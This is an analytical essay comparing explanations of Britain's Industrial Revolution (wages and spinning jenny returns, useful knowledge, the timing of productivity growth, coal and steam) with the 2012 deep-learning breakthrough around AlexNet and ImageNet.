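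In the median simulation of England, income per head grew by 0.34 per cent a year, and manufacturing's share of workers outside services rose from 23 per cent in 1700 to 49 per cent in 1850. Britain's actual performance was in the upper half of the simulated range, so on this account it was somewhat lucky. In the simulations of France, the share started at 16 per cent and reached 36.5 per cent on average. Voigtländer and Voth estimate a probability of less than 25 per cent that France would have moved into manufacturing faster than Britain. Even the best simulation of China was worse than the worst one of Britain.

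They also changed English conditions one at a time to see which mattered most. The table shows median results.

| Simulation | Growth of income per head (% a year) | Workers in manufacturing, 1850 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| England | 0.34 | 49.1 |
| England with Chinese birth rates | −0.15 | 4.6 |
| England with Chinese starting levels | 0.13 | 28.2 |
| England without poor relief | 0.33 | 48.4 |

The model lets us rank the conditions and estimate how much each one mattered, which the single historical case could not. In the model, England's pattern of births was close to indispensable, its high starting income mattered a good deal, and poor relief hardly mattered.

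The estimate for France is less secure. A probability just under 25 per cent would make Britain the clear favourite, but France would still have about the same chance of coming first as a coin has of landing heads twice in a row. The true figure may also be higher, because the model includes random variation in harvests but not in invention, which is the kind of luck Crafts had in mind. If luck in invention favoured neither country and added as much variation as the harvests do, a 25 per cent chance would become about 32 per cent, assuming the outcomes follow a bell curve.

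France's starting point is also open to doubt. Voigtländer and Voth had no direct count of French manufacturing workers in 1700, so they inferred the share of workers in manufacturing from the share of people living in towns, which they put at 9.2 per cent in France and 13.3 per cent in England. Rostow's figures give about 17 per cent for both countries. The two sources probably use different minimum sizes for a town. If France was as urban as Britain, the same method would give both countries the same share of workers in manufacturing. The simulations with Chinese starting levels show how much starting levels can matter.

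Two other assumptions affect the comparison. Voigtländer and Voth held the French birth rate constant, which probably understates France's chances, since the rate fell after 1800. They also left out foreign trade, on the grounds that exports were only 15 to 20 per cent of British output. That is reasonable for the economy as a whole but harder to justify for cotton, because Britain imported all its raw cotton and exported a great deal of cloth.

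The most important number in the model is the strength of the link between machines and productivity. Voigtländer and Voth estimated it from four periods of British history between 1700 and 1860, over which growth in both capital and productivity sped up. They acknowledge that better technology could instead have led people to invest. They then applied the British figure to France, so their estimate of what France could have done rests on data from the first country to industrialise.

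## Britain's breakthrough: incentives, knowledge and energy

Crafts came to accept that eighteenth-century Britain had more potential for growth than France, whatever part chance played in the great inventions. Economic historians still disagree about where that potential came from. Robert Allen thinks British prices made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Mokyr puts more weight on useful knowledge and people able to apply it. Recent estimates of English productivity since the Middle Ages help us judge both views, because they show when growth began and how much coal later contributed to it.

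### Machines that paid in Britain

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, Allen (2010) explains Britain's breakthrough in terms of wages and fuel. In the late fifteenth century, building labourers earned similar wages across Europe. By the eighteenth, a labourer in north-western Europe earned about four times what his family needed for bare subsistence, while labourers in most of central and southern Europe and Asia earned little more than that minimum. Britain also had very cheap energy near its coal mines, so a machine that used capital and coal in place of labour saved more money there than elsewhere. Allen thinks the ideas behind most of the inventions were simple but developing them was hard, and that backers would pay for development only where people were going to use the machine.

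Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, works this out for the spinning jenny. Let J be the price of a jenny, w a spinner's daily wage, ΔL the number of working days the machine saves in a year, and m the yearly cost of repairs. The rate of return is the r that solves

J = Σ (wΔL − m) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where t runs from 1 to 10, because a jenny lasted about ten years. Most women who spun at home did so part-time. In Allen's central case they put in the equivalent of 100 full days a year, and the jenny tripled their output per day, so they could spin the same yarn in 33 days and save 67. The wages come from Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who recorded them in the late 1780s.

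| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny with 24 spindles | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Days' wages needed to buy a jenny | 134 | 311 |
| Wages saved in a year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Repairs in a year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments paid about 15 per cent, so on these figures a jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. When Allen varied the hours worked and the gain in output, the English return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent, and the French return reached 15 per cent only in the most favourable case.

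Spinners' behaviour fits this calculation. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories. The French knew about the machine. John Holker, an English exile who had become a French inspector of manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire for one in 1771. The government promoted copies of it, but cottage spinners did not adopt them.

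Wages matter less in Allen's calculation than his argument suggests. At Young's exchange rate of two sous to the penny, a French jenny cost two-thirds more than an English one, while French wages were only 28 per cent lower. At French wages and the English jenny price, Allen's formula gives a return of about 22 per cent, enough to make the purchase worthwhile. At English wages and the French price, the return is about 15 per cent. The low price of English jennies therefore explains more of the gap between English and French returns than high English wages do. This is compatible with Allen's general claim, which concerns wages relative to the cost of capital, but it raises the question of why the English could build jennies so cheaply. The jenny prices are also uncertain, because Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies and halved them.

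Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object to a different assumption, that Allen's spinner makes no more yarn after buying the expensive machine and so leaves it idle for most of the year. If she instead keeps working 100 days and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139 per cent in England and 53.5 per cent in France. The jenny would then have paid in both countries, leaving French reluctance to adopt it unexplained.

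Allen replied in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) that the machine was still much more profitable in England. According to Humphries and Schneider, two economic historians who dispute his wage figures, he also argued that spinners probably aimed at a certain level of consumption and worked only as much as they needed to reach it. Neither reply explains why French spinners would turn down a return of more than 50 per cent, but perhaps they could not have earned it. One spinner could triple her output without affecting the price of yarn, but if all of them did, the price would fall unless buyers wanted far more yarn. In another paper, Gragnolati and colleagues argue that the jenny paid only where sales grew enough to cover its cost, and that for some time this was true only in England. If so, economics still explains the difference, but the size of the market matters as much as wages.

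Allen's argument about why the jenny was invented is less secure than his argument about why it was used. He estimates that developing it cost no more than £500, and argues that nobody in France had reason to spend even that, because the machine would not have been profitable there. Yet French inventors had come close to it in the 1740s and 1750s, so some people there evidently thought the effort worthwhile.

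High wages do not explain why the spinning jenny was invented when it was, because English wages had been high enough to justify one since about 1650. Allen adds that cotton consumption was growing from the middle of the eighteenth century, which increased the reward for a better spinning machine. This also helps explain why the jenny was not invented by the Dutch, who had high wages but no cotton industry. High wages and a growing cotton trade are a more plausible explanation together than either is alone, although the trade was growing in France too.

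### How dear was British labour?

Allen compares countries using the pay of building workers, and most of the London evidence comes from the accounts of large institutions such as Greenwich Hospital. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, argues that historians have misread these accounts. By the late seventeenth century, institutions had stopped hiring labourers and craftsmen directly and paid contractors instead. The "day wages" in the records are what the contractors charged, and the workers received 20 to 30 per cent less. On Stephenson's figures, London wages were below those in Amsterdam and little higher than elsewhere in north-western Europe until 1780.

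Allen (2017), in *Real Wages Once More*, answers with Stephenson's own best evidence, a payroll recording 378 daily payments in 1700 and 1701 to masons employed by William Kempster, a mason who worked on St Paul's Cathedral. The two most common rates were 24 and 30 pence, which Allen takes to be the pay of journeymen and master craftsmen respectively. Greenwich Hospital was paying 30 pence at the time, so its records matched the pay of masters but overstated that of journeymen. Allen estimates the average error at 18 per cent for labourers and probably less than 10 per cent for craftsmen. Stephenson (2018), in *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770*, has since argued that the labourers in these records were semi-skilled, and that unskilled men often earned little more than half the usual figure.

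Even the larger corrections would leave British wages well above those of Delhi or Beijing. The corrections matter more for the comparison with France and the Netherlands, because Allen needs to explain why Britain industrialised before them.

The jenny calculation depends on what women earned by spinning. On Allen's central assumptions, the English return would fall to 15 per cent if a full day's spinning paid about 3.8 pence instead of 6.25. *Spinning the industrial revolution* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) collects evidence on spinners' pay and output from sources including poor-relief accounts, spinning schools and the merchants who sent work out to cottages. It concludes that there was no "high wage economy" in spinning. *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen, 2018) objects that Humphries and Schneider do not know how many hours the women worked. This objection is serious because a woman who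 earned 2.5 pence by spinning for 40 per cent of the day was paid at exactly Allen's rate. Humphries and Schneider also calculate earnings from piece rates, which avoids the problem only if they know how much a woman could spin in a full day.

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, in *Precocious Albion*, accept that British wages were high but doubt that British labour was expensive. They think British workers were better fed and better trained and so did more work in a day. They quote Arthur Young, whose wage figures Allen uses, as saying that "labour is generally in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest".

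An English spinner earned 39 per cent more than a French one. If she also spun 39 per cent more yarn, a merchant paid the same to have a pound of yarn spun in both countries. The jenny could still have been a better purchase for her, because each day it saved was worth more relative to the machine's price. But her high wage would then reflect her productivity, and an explanation would have to begin with whatever made her productive.

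Kelly and colleagues also point out that many inventions of the period, such as gas lighting, chlorine bleaching and the marine chronometer, were new or greatly improved products and did not obviously save labour. Machines also sometimes spread to places where Allen's theory would not predict them. In 1807 Young found spinning jennies at Witney in Oxfordshire, where wages were low and coal was far away.

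The same three historians later compared English counties in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023) to see which conditions in the 1760s were associated with industrial growth over the next seventy years. Industry grew in counties that had started with low wages and strong mechanical skills. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little. This is better evidence than a comparison of two countries, because there were dozens of counties and they shared a government and a legal system. The finding counts against the idea that high wages led to mechanisation in particular places within England. It does not directly test Allen's claim about nations, since wages that were low by English standards may still have been high by French standards.

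### Useful knowledge and the people who could apply it

Mokyr's three prerequisites are mechanical skill, useful science and an open society. The steam engine supports the claim that science was necessary, while the spinning jenny counts against it.

Hargreaves was an illiterate handloom weaver. His spinning jenny copied the movements of a woman at a spinning wheel, and his first backer was a small farmer and cloth merchant. Allen concludes that science contributed nothing to the jenny. Openness and secure property rights also contributed little, since mobs twice wrecked Hargreaves's machines and he failed to enforce his patent.

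The steam engine depended on scientific discoveries about atmospheric pressure. Galileo suspected that air had weight, and his secretary Torricelli proved it with the barometer. Otto von Guericke then showed that when he pumped the air out of a cylinder, the atmosphere pushed a piston down hard enough to lift heavy weights. Denis Papin created the vacuum without a pump by filling the cylinder with steam and letting it condense. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen used such a piston to drive a pump that drained mines. Although most of the scientists came from Italy, Germany and France, the practical engine came from Britain. Allen attributes this to Britain's coal mines, which needed draining and could fuel the engine with waste coal that nobody would buy.

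Skill is harder to separate from incentives. Richard Arkwright employed clockmakers for five years to design the water frame's gearing, and he could find them because southern Lancashire made parts for the world's largest watch industry. Allen argues that the industry was so large because well-paid British people bought watches. If he is right, high wages helped to produce the skills that Mokyr and his colleagues treat as an alternative explanation. Skilled metalworkers might also be why jennies were cheap in England.

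*Precocious Albion* models how a small difference in skill could have large effects. Scientific knowledge grows at the same rate for every country, but artisans can use it only if they have enough skill. Skill depends on income, because income affects how well parents can feed and train their children. For a long time new knowledge has no effect in either England or France, because too few people can apply it. Eventually knowledge reaches the threshold at which English artisans begin to use it, which is slightly lower than the threshold in France. Incomes rise, the next generation is more skilled, and England moves ahead quickly. France follows when knowledge reaches its higher threshold. The model shows that gradual change can produce a sudden divergence, but its thresholds are not measured, so it cannot predict whether the divergence should have come in 1770 or 1870.

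Mokyr's theory explains the improvement of early machines better than their invention. Song craftsmen had built a water-powered spinning machine, but nothing followed from it. British mechanics turned the jenny into the mule within fifteen years, and engineers went on improving Newcomen's engine for more than a century. A good explanation for this difference is that Britain had people who knew why machines worked and could cut metal accurately enough to change them. This explains the jenny itself less well, because many people in earlier centuries could have understood it.

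The Nobel committee awarded the 2025 economics prize "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Half went to Mokyr for identifying the prerequisites, and half to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for a mathematical theory of how new products and methods displace old ones. Explaining growth is a bigger claim than identifying its prerequisites, because necessary conditions do not show that growth had to happen, that it had to happen in Britain, or that it had to happen at any particular speed. Allen doubts that Mokyr's educated elite of a few thousand people can account for inventors like Hargreaves. The economists who have dated English growth most carefully find the timing of cultural change reasonably close to their own dates, but add that it is hard to say exactly what date cultural theories imply.

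### When productivity began to rise

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity, because in a farming economy they also rise when the population falls. After the Black Death of 1348, each survivor had more land to work, so each worker produced more and employers had to pay more, even though farming methods had not improved.

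To separate the two effects, they use a relation between wages and population. In its simplest form it is

log W = constant + log A − α log L

where W is the real wage, L the number of workers and A productivity, meaning how much people can produce from given amounts of land and labour. The number α measures how steeply wages fall as more workers share the same land. If wages and population change but A does not, the economy moves along a fixed line. If A rises, the line shifts up.

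The slope of the line relating wages to population can be estimated from the Black Death, which cut the population sharply for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. The response of wages gives an α of 0.70, so halving the population raises wages by about 60 per cent. England moved along one such line from 1300 to 1630. Its population halved between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose, and then recovered while wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. After that, both began to rise, taking England above the old line.

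The full model adds capital and lets population respond to income. In this model, productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth of 2 per cent a decade was too slow for anyone living through it to notice, but over two centuries it adds up to nearly 50 per cent.

Growth therefore began almost ninety years before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which makes it hard to argue that the revolution started it. The revolution strengthened Parliament and, in Douglass North and Barry Weingast's well-known argument, made property secure enough for investment. Bouscasse and colleagues also found no jump in growth soon after 1688, or after the Civil War of the 1640s. The steam engine, the spinning jenny and Torricelli's barometer also came too late to have started the growth.

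The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600, but it is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1680 is 73 per cent. Support for 1600 is stronger in the fuller versions.

Stephenson's work raises another doubt, because the main wage series comes from building workers. If contractors took over during the seventeenth century, recorded wages would have risen above what workers were actually paid around when productivity seems to have started growing. But Bouscasse and colleagues get similar results using the wages of farm labourers or the incomes of workers hired by the year, so contractors are unlikely to explain all of the apparent growth.

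Several developments came early enough to have started the growth. Henry VIII had seized and sold the monasteries' land, farmers had gained firmer rights to their holdings, printing had spread literacy, and trade was expanding. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. We cannot tell from timing which of these developments mattered most, and it is not clear that any one of them was a trigger. Printing reached England more than a century before 1600, while the Virginia Company founded its first permanent settlement in 1607.

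An early start to growth also doesn't refute theories about what came later. Parliament may have helped growth continue after 1688. Allen's theory depends on an early start, because he argues that seventeenth-century trade produced the high wages that made machines profitable in the eighteenth century. His evidence shows that British wages, measured relative to the cost of capital, pulled away from French wages after about 1600.

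The result poses one difficulty for Mokyr's account, because English productivity grew for some two hundred years while science contributed little to production. Perhaps this growth would have faded, as Dutch growth did, if science had not begun to contribute more in time. Or perhaps craftsmen could keep improving their methods for longer than Mokyr allows. We cannot tell which from the English record, because science did come to play a larger part.

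### Coal in place of land

Output grew much faster in the early nineteenth century than a productivity gain of 5 per cent a decade would suggest. Bouscasse and colleagues explain this by production coming to depend less on land. Land limited output in the old economy, as human labour may in a more automated one. People could not make more land, and it supplied nearly all their energy, as food for workers, fodder for horses and oxen, and firewood. Coal supplied energy without using fields or forests. Pomeranz had made a similar argument about Britain's advantage over the Yangzi Delta, but Bouscasse and colleagues quantify it.

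In the model, land's weight in production fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860. A weight of 0.54 means that 1 per cent more land would have raised output by 0.54 per cent. The evidence for the fall in land's weight is that rents rose only modestly after 1760, even though population and capital grew enormously. If land had stayed as important, competition for it would have pushed rents up much more.

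The fall in land's weight matters because England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If productivity is unchanged, a doubling of the population cuts wages by about 38 per cent at land's old weight and by about 27 per cent at its 1860 weight. Wages rose instead. Bouscasse and colleagues find that, to explain this, productivity must have grown by 16 per cent a decade after 1800 if land's weight is held constant, but by only 5 per cent if the weight is allowed to fall.

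The two versions describe the same growth, and whether coal's effect counts as higher productivity or as a change in the structure of the economy depends on how detailed the model is, as Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge. But the detailed version helps to explain why growth lasted. In a farming economy, as in Elvin's model of China, population growth reduces the wage gains from higher productivity, and wages settle where the two forces balance. In a version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model that allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land kept its old importance, and nineteenfold if land's importance were at its lower 1860 level.

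Energy figures for England and Wales show how early the change began. Bouscasse and colleagues take the figures, which are in petajoules, from the historian E. A. Wrigley.

| Year | All energy | Coal | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 65 | 7 | 11% |
| 1700 | 169 | 84 | 50% |
| 1750 | 231 | 141 | 61% |
| 1800 | 517 | 409 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,835 | 1,689 | 92% |

Coal already provided half the country's energy in 1700, twelve years before Newcomen's engine. Londoners had turned to it for heating from about 1580, when charcoal came to cost twice as much for the same energy. The model keeps land's importance fixed until the 1760s because its figures for rents and capital begin in 1760. Some of the productivity growth it shows after 1600 may therefore have been an earlier stage of the same shift away from dependence on land. If so, coal could help explain why growth began as well as why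 it accelerated.

### Why steam took so long

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute land's declining importance mainly to steam power. This is doubtful for the first decades after 1760, because people burned most coal for heat and steam engines were still few. Crafts estimates that steam added very little to productivity growth before 1830 and far more after 1850. By 1830, Newcomen's engine was more than a century old.

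One reason was that early engines used so much fuel. An engine of 1727 burned 44 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. At that rate, a 20-horsepower engine running for 4,000 hours a year would have needed about 1,600 tons. This hardly mattered at a colliery that could burn its own waste coal, but a mill owner far from the mines would have had to buy the coal and pay to move it. By 1847, improvements by John Smeaton, James Watt, Richard Trevithick and many less famous engineers had cut consumption to 3 pounds. A 20-horsepower engine running the same hours then needed about 110 tons, so its owner could pay nearly fifteen times as much per ton and have the same fuel bill.

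The other reason is that a new source of power saves only the difference between its cost and that of the old one. Early steam engines competed with water wheels and horses, which were often cheap. Suppose power accounts for 2 per cent of a country's costs, and steam takes over a quarter of the work at a 20 per cent lower price. The country saves 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.1 per cent of its output, which over thirty years adds about 0.003 percentage points a year to growth. Suppose instead that cheaper engines also drive trains and ships. The work steam could do now accounts for 10 per cent of costs, and steam does three-quarters of it at half the old price. The saving is 3.75 per cent, which over twenty years adds nearly 0.2 points a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same technology can go from negligible to important without any single breakthrough.

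The improvements also let people use steam power in more places. Newcomen's engine was worth running almost only on a coalfield, which is why Allen thinks nobody outside Britain would have developed it. Improved engines burned only 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, so the price of coal mattered little and manufacturers in countries with expensive fuel could run them at a profit. By the middle of the nineteenth century, people no longer needed the cheap local coal that had been a condition for developing the steam engine.

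## Deep learning in 2012: compute, data and algorithms together

Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before they added much to British productivity. For neural networks, the comparable delay was about twenty years. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Researchers train it by adjusting the strengths of the connections (its parameters) until it handles a set of examples correctly. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units. On the standard account, it took off in 2012 because fast enough chips, large enough datasets and good enough algorithms were all available for the first time.

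A single case in which the conditions and the outcome appeared together is weak evidence for a list of prerequisites, as with Britain's industrialisation. But deep learning is much better documented. Researchers dated their papers, published their error rates and competed every year on nearly the same task, so we can check what happened when they used only some of the ingredients.

### What AlexNet was

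The date 2012 comes from a contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Teams wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if none matched the label.

For most programs at the time, researchers designed features by hand, such as a summary of the directions of the edges in each small patch of a picture, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on those features. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described a program, now called AlexNet, that learned its own features from the raw pixels.

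AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds wherever its pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, appears. The network therefore does not have to learn the same pattern separately for every position. Later layers combine these responses into more complex patterns, and the last layer gives a probability for each category. The training method, backpropagation, calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts that parameter slightly to reduce the error.

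The network had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the set about 90 times. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which people normally bought for video games.

Their winning entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, a team from Tokyo that used hand-designed features. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on extra photographs. Using only the organisers' photographs, five networks together had an error rate of 16.4 per cent and a single network 18.2 per cent, so most of the lead came from the basic design.

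### When each ingredient arrived

Between 1989 and 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks by backpropagation to read handwritten digits, but computers were then far too slow to train anything like AlexNet. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) estimated that a desktop computer from 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from the early 1990s, and that graphics chips made training a further 50 to 100 times faster. The combined speedup is at least 3 million times. At that ratio, six days of training would have taken about 50,000 years in 1991.

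Graphics chips suit neural networks because they carry out many simple calculations at once. According to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), until 2007 programmers could use the chips for this only by rewriting the problem as a series of graphics operations. A few people did so. The survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, mentions a neural network that ran on a graphics chip in 2004. This kind of computing was therefore possible before 2007, but became much easier that year.

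The ImageNet dataset appeared in 2009. By May 2010 it had more than 11 million images in 15,500 categories, according to the *ImageNet Spring 2010 Release announcement* (Li, 2010). PASCAL VOC, the best-established contest of the time, had 19,737 images in 20 categories. ImageNet had prerequisites of its own. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and that the organisers needed online pieceworkers because a small group could no longer do the labelling.

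The date for algorithms depends on which algorithms the list includes. Convolution and backpropagation were more than twenty years old in 2012, but AlexNet also used two newer methods. The first was a simpler rule for the output of each unit, which Hinton and a colleague had described in 2010. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network using this rule learned six times faster than one using the older rule. The second was dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012. Dropout switches off half the units in some layers at random during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training pictures instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

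Compute, data and algorithms were all available by 2009 if "algorithms" means convolutional networks, but not until a few months before the 2012 contest if it includes dropout. The term is broad enough to fit both dates, so it does little to explain why the breakthrough came in 2012.

### Two contests without a deep network

The contest ran twice before AlexNet entered. The error rates in the table are for programs trained only on the supplied photographs, and the team counts for 2013 and 2014 cover all of the contest's tasks.

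| Year | Teams | Winning error (%) | Fall from the year before | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2 | – | hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8 | 9% | hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4 | 36% | deep network |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7 | 29% | deep networks |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7 | 43% | deep network |

Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011. The team that came last in the official 2010 results used a neural network, but only to shrink its hand-designed features. The organisers may have unintentionally encouraged the usual approach by supplying ready-made features and a baseline program so that more people could take part. In 2011 a team from Amsterdam trained its classifier on a graphics chip, so it had the data and the hardware but not a deep network. Its error rate was 31.0 per cent.

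Krizhevsky and colleagues later showed that the data had been good enough for two years. They trained a network on the 2010 photographs, and its error rate on the 2010 test set was 17.0 per cent. The 2010 winner's had been 28.2 per cent, and the best anyone else had published since then was 25.7 per cent.

It is less clear whether anyone could have built such a network in 2010. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that spreading a larger network over two cards cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, rescaling the units' outputs cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network condensed its filters' responses cut it by 0.3. If these effects add up, a network without these refinements would have had an error rate of about 19.7 per cent and still won easily. But they gave no error rate for a network without dropout, and said only that it memorised the training data to a substantial degree. A team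 in 2011 would have needed another way to limit this memorisation, perhaps a smaller network, which would have been somewhat less accurate.

The older methods were no longer improving much. The best 2012 entry other than AlexNet did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, though the organisers had changed some of the categories.

### Cireşan's earlier wins

Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, were meanwhile training deep convolutional networks on graphics chips. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier et al., January 2011) reported the best published results on three standard image tests. SwissCognitive's *interview with jurgen schmidhuber* (2021) lists four contests the group went on to win before AlexNet's victory: Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011, then image segmentation and the detection of objects in large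 medical images in 2012.

The most striking result was on traffic signs, where the networks misread 0.56 per cent and human test subjects misread 1.19 per cent. Compared with the winner, the second-placed entry, another neural network from LeCun's team, made about three times as many errors, and the best method without a neural network made about six times as many.

These wins show that deep networks could beat other methods without ImageNet. Cireşan and colleagues used 26,640 training images for the traffic signs, about a forty-fifth of what AlexNet had, and nearly 940,000 for the 3,755 Chinese characters. The amount of data a network needs depends on the task, and sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is harder than recognising a few dozen kinds of road sign.

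Graphics chips were closer to being necessary. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that training on the Chinese characters would have taken more than a year on an ordinary processor, compared with a few days on their graphics chips. A team could have waited a year for one network, but it could hardly have developed the method that way, because researchers have to train many networks to find out which designs work.

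By early 2011 all three ingredients existed, at least in their broad forms, but different groups had them. Entrants in the ImageNet contest had the photographs, and IDSIA had the fast convolutional networks. Each ingredient may well have been an INUS condition, a necessary part of a sufficient package, but somebody still had to assemble the package, and a list of what exists in the world leaves out that step.

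The list predicts the timing better than the lists for Britain did. Someone who had the correct list in 2010 and expected a breakthrough at once would have been only about two years early. A breakthrough on ImageNet would probably have come within a few years even if Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had worked on something else, because at least two other groups had deep networks that were winning or nearly winning contests. As in Crafts's race between Britain and France, it is easier to explain why somebody succeeded than why this team did.

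### A win that people noticed

Deep networks had begun to beat other methods by 2011, but judging by the contest record, most researchers switched to them after September 2012. The date of the transition therefore depends on which of these changes it refers to. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that more teams took part that year than in the previous three years combined.

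Researchers did not switch to deep learning in 2011. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that IDSIA's four wins had far less effect on the field than AlexNet's. They quote Matthew Zeiler, who won the 2013 contest, as saying that promising results in speech recognition had not taken off publicly either. Schmidhuber remembers it differently and told SwissCognitive that the 2011 results immediately attracted great interest from industry. But KDnuggets' *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions* (2012) reprints an interview from late November 2012 that cites a *New York Times* report on the traffic-sign win published a few days earlier, fifteen months after the contest and two months after AlexNet's win.

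Part of the answer is that ImageNet was harder and more general. Success with traffic signs might not carry over to other objects, but a program that could recognise 1,000 kinds of object might learn to recognise almost anything. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the contest rather than the dataset, because every team trained on the same images and faced the same test. The shared contest did make AlexNet's lead indisputable, but it had produced only modest progress in its first two years, so a contest and a large dataset were not enough without a deep network.

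Dotan and Milli also argue that the contest favoured deep learning because it rewarded only accuracy and supplied a huge amount of data, while many other methods do better when data is scarce. Deep networks might have looked less promising if the field had scored programs on how much they learned from a hundred pictures, or how little electricity they used. This is a good reason not to treat the contest as a neutral measure of progress. But deep networks had also won on the much smaller traffic-sign dataset, so their success did not depend entirely on ImageNet's size.

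The win then increased the supply of software and compute. Dotan and Milli describe how Google and Facebook built free software that made networks much easier to write, and how companies designed chips specifically for deep learning. They cite an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the most notable training runs doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards, or roughly 1.4-fold growth a year before and elevenfold after. Habakkuk objected that many of Rostow's preconditions arrived during the take-off they were supposed to explain. The same is true of most of the compute that deep learning has used. Two graphics cards were enough to start with, and the very large investments came after the win.

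The three-part list also leaves out the people who kept working on neural networks while they were out of favour. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for this work, recalled that most computer vision researchers had abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. LeCun had not, and Krizhevsky and colleagues cite his work on them from 1990, 2004 and 2010. The research also needed funding. Cireşan's came from a Swiss government commission for innovation, under a project called "Intelligent Fill in Form", a name that suggests a narrow practical aim. It is hard to say how much money or persistence was necessary, since nobody has compared these groups with others that gave up or lost their funding.

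### The hardware lottery

Demand from video game players had made graphics chips fast and cheap by 2012. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker adds that this can delay progress, because a good idea looks like a failure until suitable machines exist. Convolutional networks fit this description for most of the 1990s and 2000s. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats AlexNet as the point when the available hardware began to favour them.

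If Hooker is right, how much a method gains from more compute depends on how well it suits the available hardware. Suppose two methods would be equally accurate after the same number of calculations, but a graphics chip runs the first 50 times as fast as an ordinary processor does and the second only twice as fast. In a week, researchers can give the first method 25 times as much training, so it will probably be more accurate. An observer who saw only the results would conclude that the first method was the better idea.

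The record supports part of this argument. Nobody designed the GTX 580 to recognise photographs, so it was luck that it suited neural networks so well. It is much harder to establish whether the losing ideas were as good. The Amsterdam team also used a graphics chip, but its classifier did not come close to AlexNet's accuracy, which suggests that the chips were not the whole explanation. But a fair test would need chips designed around another method, and years of work by people who believed in it.

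Researchers can also influence which chips exist. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. Neural networks had this effect after 2012, when their success created a market for specialised chips. Hooker worries that such chips make it increasingly expensive to try other approaches.

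### Was the list written beforehand?

Researchers had stated the main prerequisites before AlexNet won, which matters because a list compiled after the event is almost certain to fit it. In February 2012, seven months before the contest, Cireşan and colleagues wrote that deep networks had long been hard to train, that computers and graphics chips were now fast enough, and that with enough labelled data their networks needed no further tricks. Others may have said this earlier. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much the same explanation later that year, writing that current graphics chips were powerful enough to train large convolutional networks and that ImageNet had enough labelled examples.

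But both groups were explaining results they already had. In 2009, experts listing the prerequisites could easily have included unsupervised pre-training (first training a network on unlabelled data) and left out a million labelled photographs. When the ImageNet dataset appeared that year, sceptics asked why anyone would want thousands of categories when programs could not yet recognise one object well. Many researchers also thought that deep networks worked best with pre-training. Cireşan and colleagues set out to show that it was unnecessary, and AlexNet did without it too, although Krizhevsky and colleagues still expected it to help.

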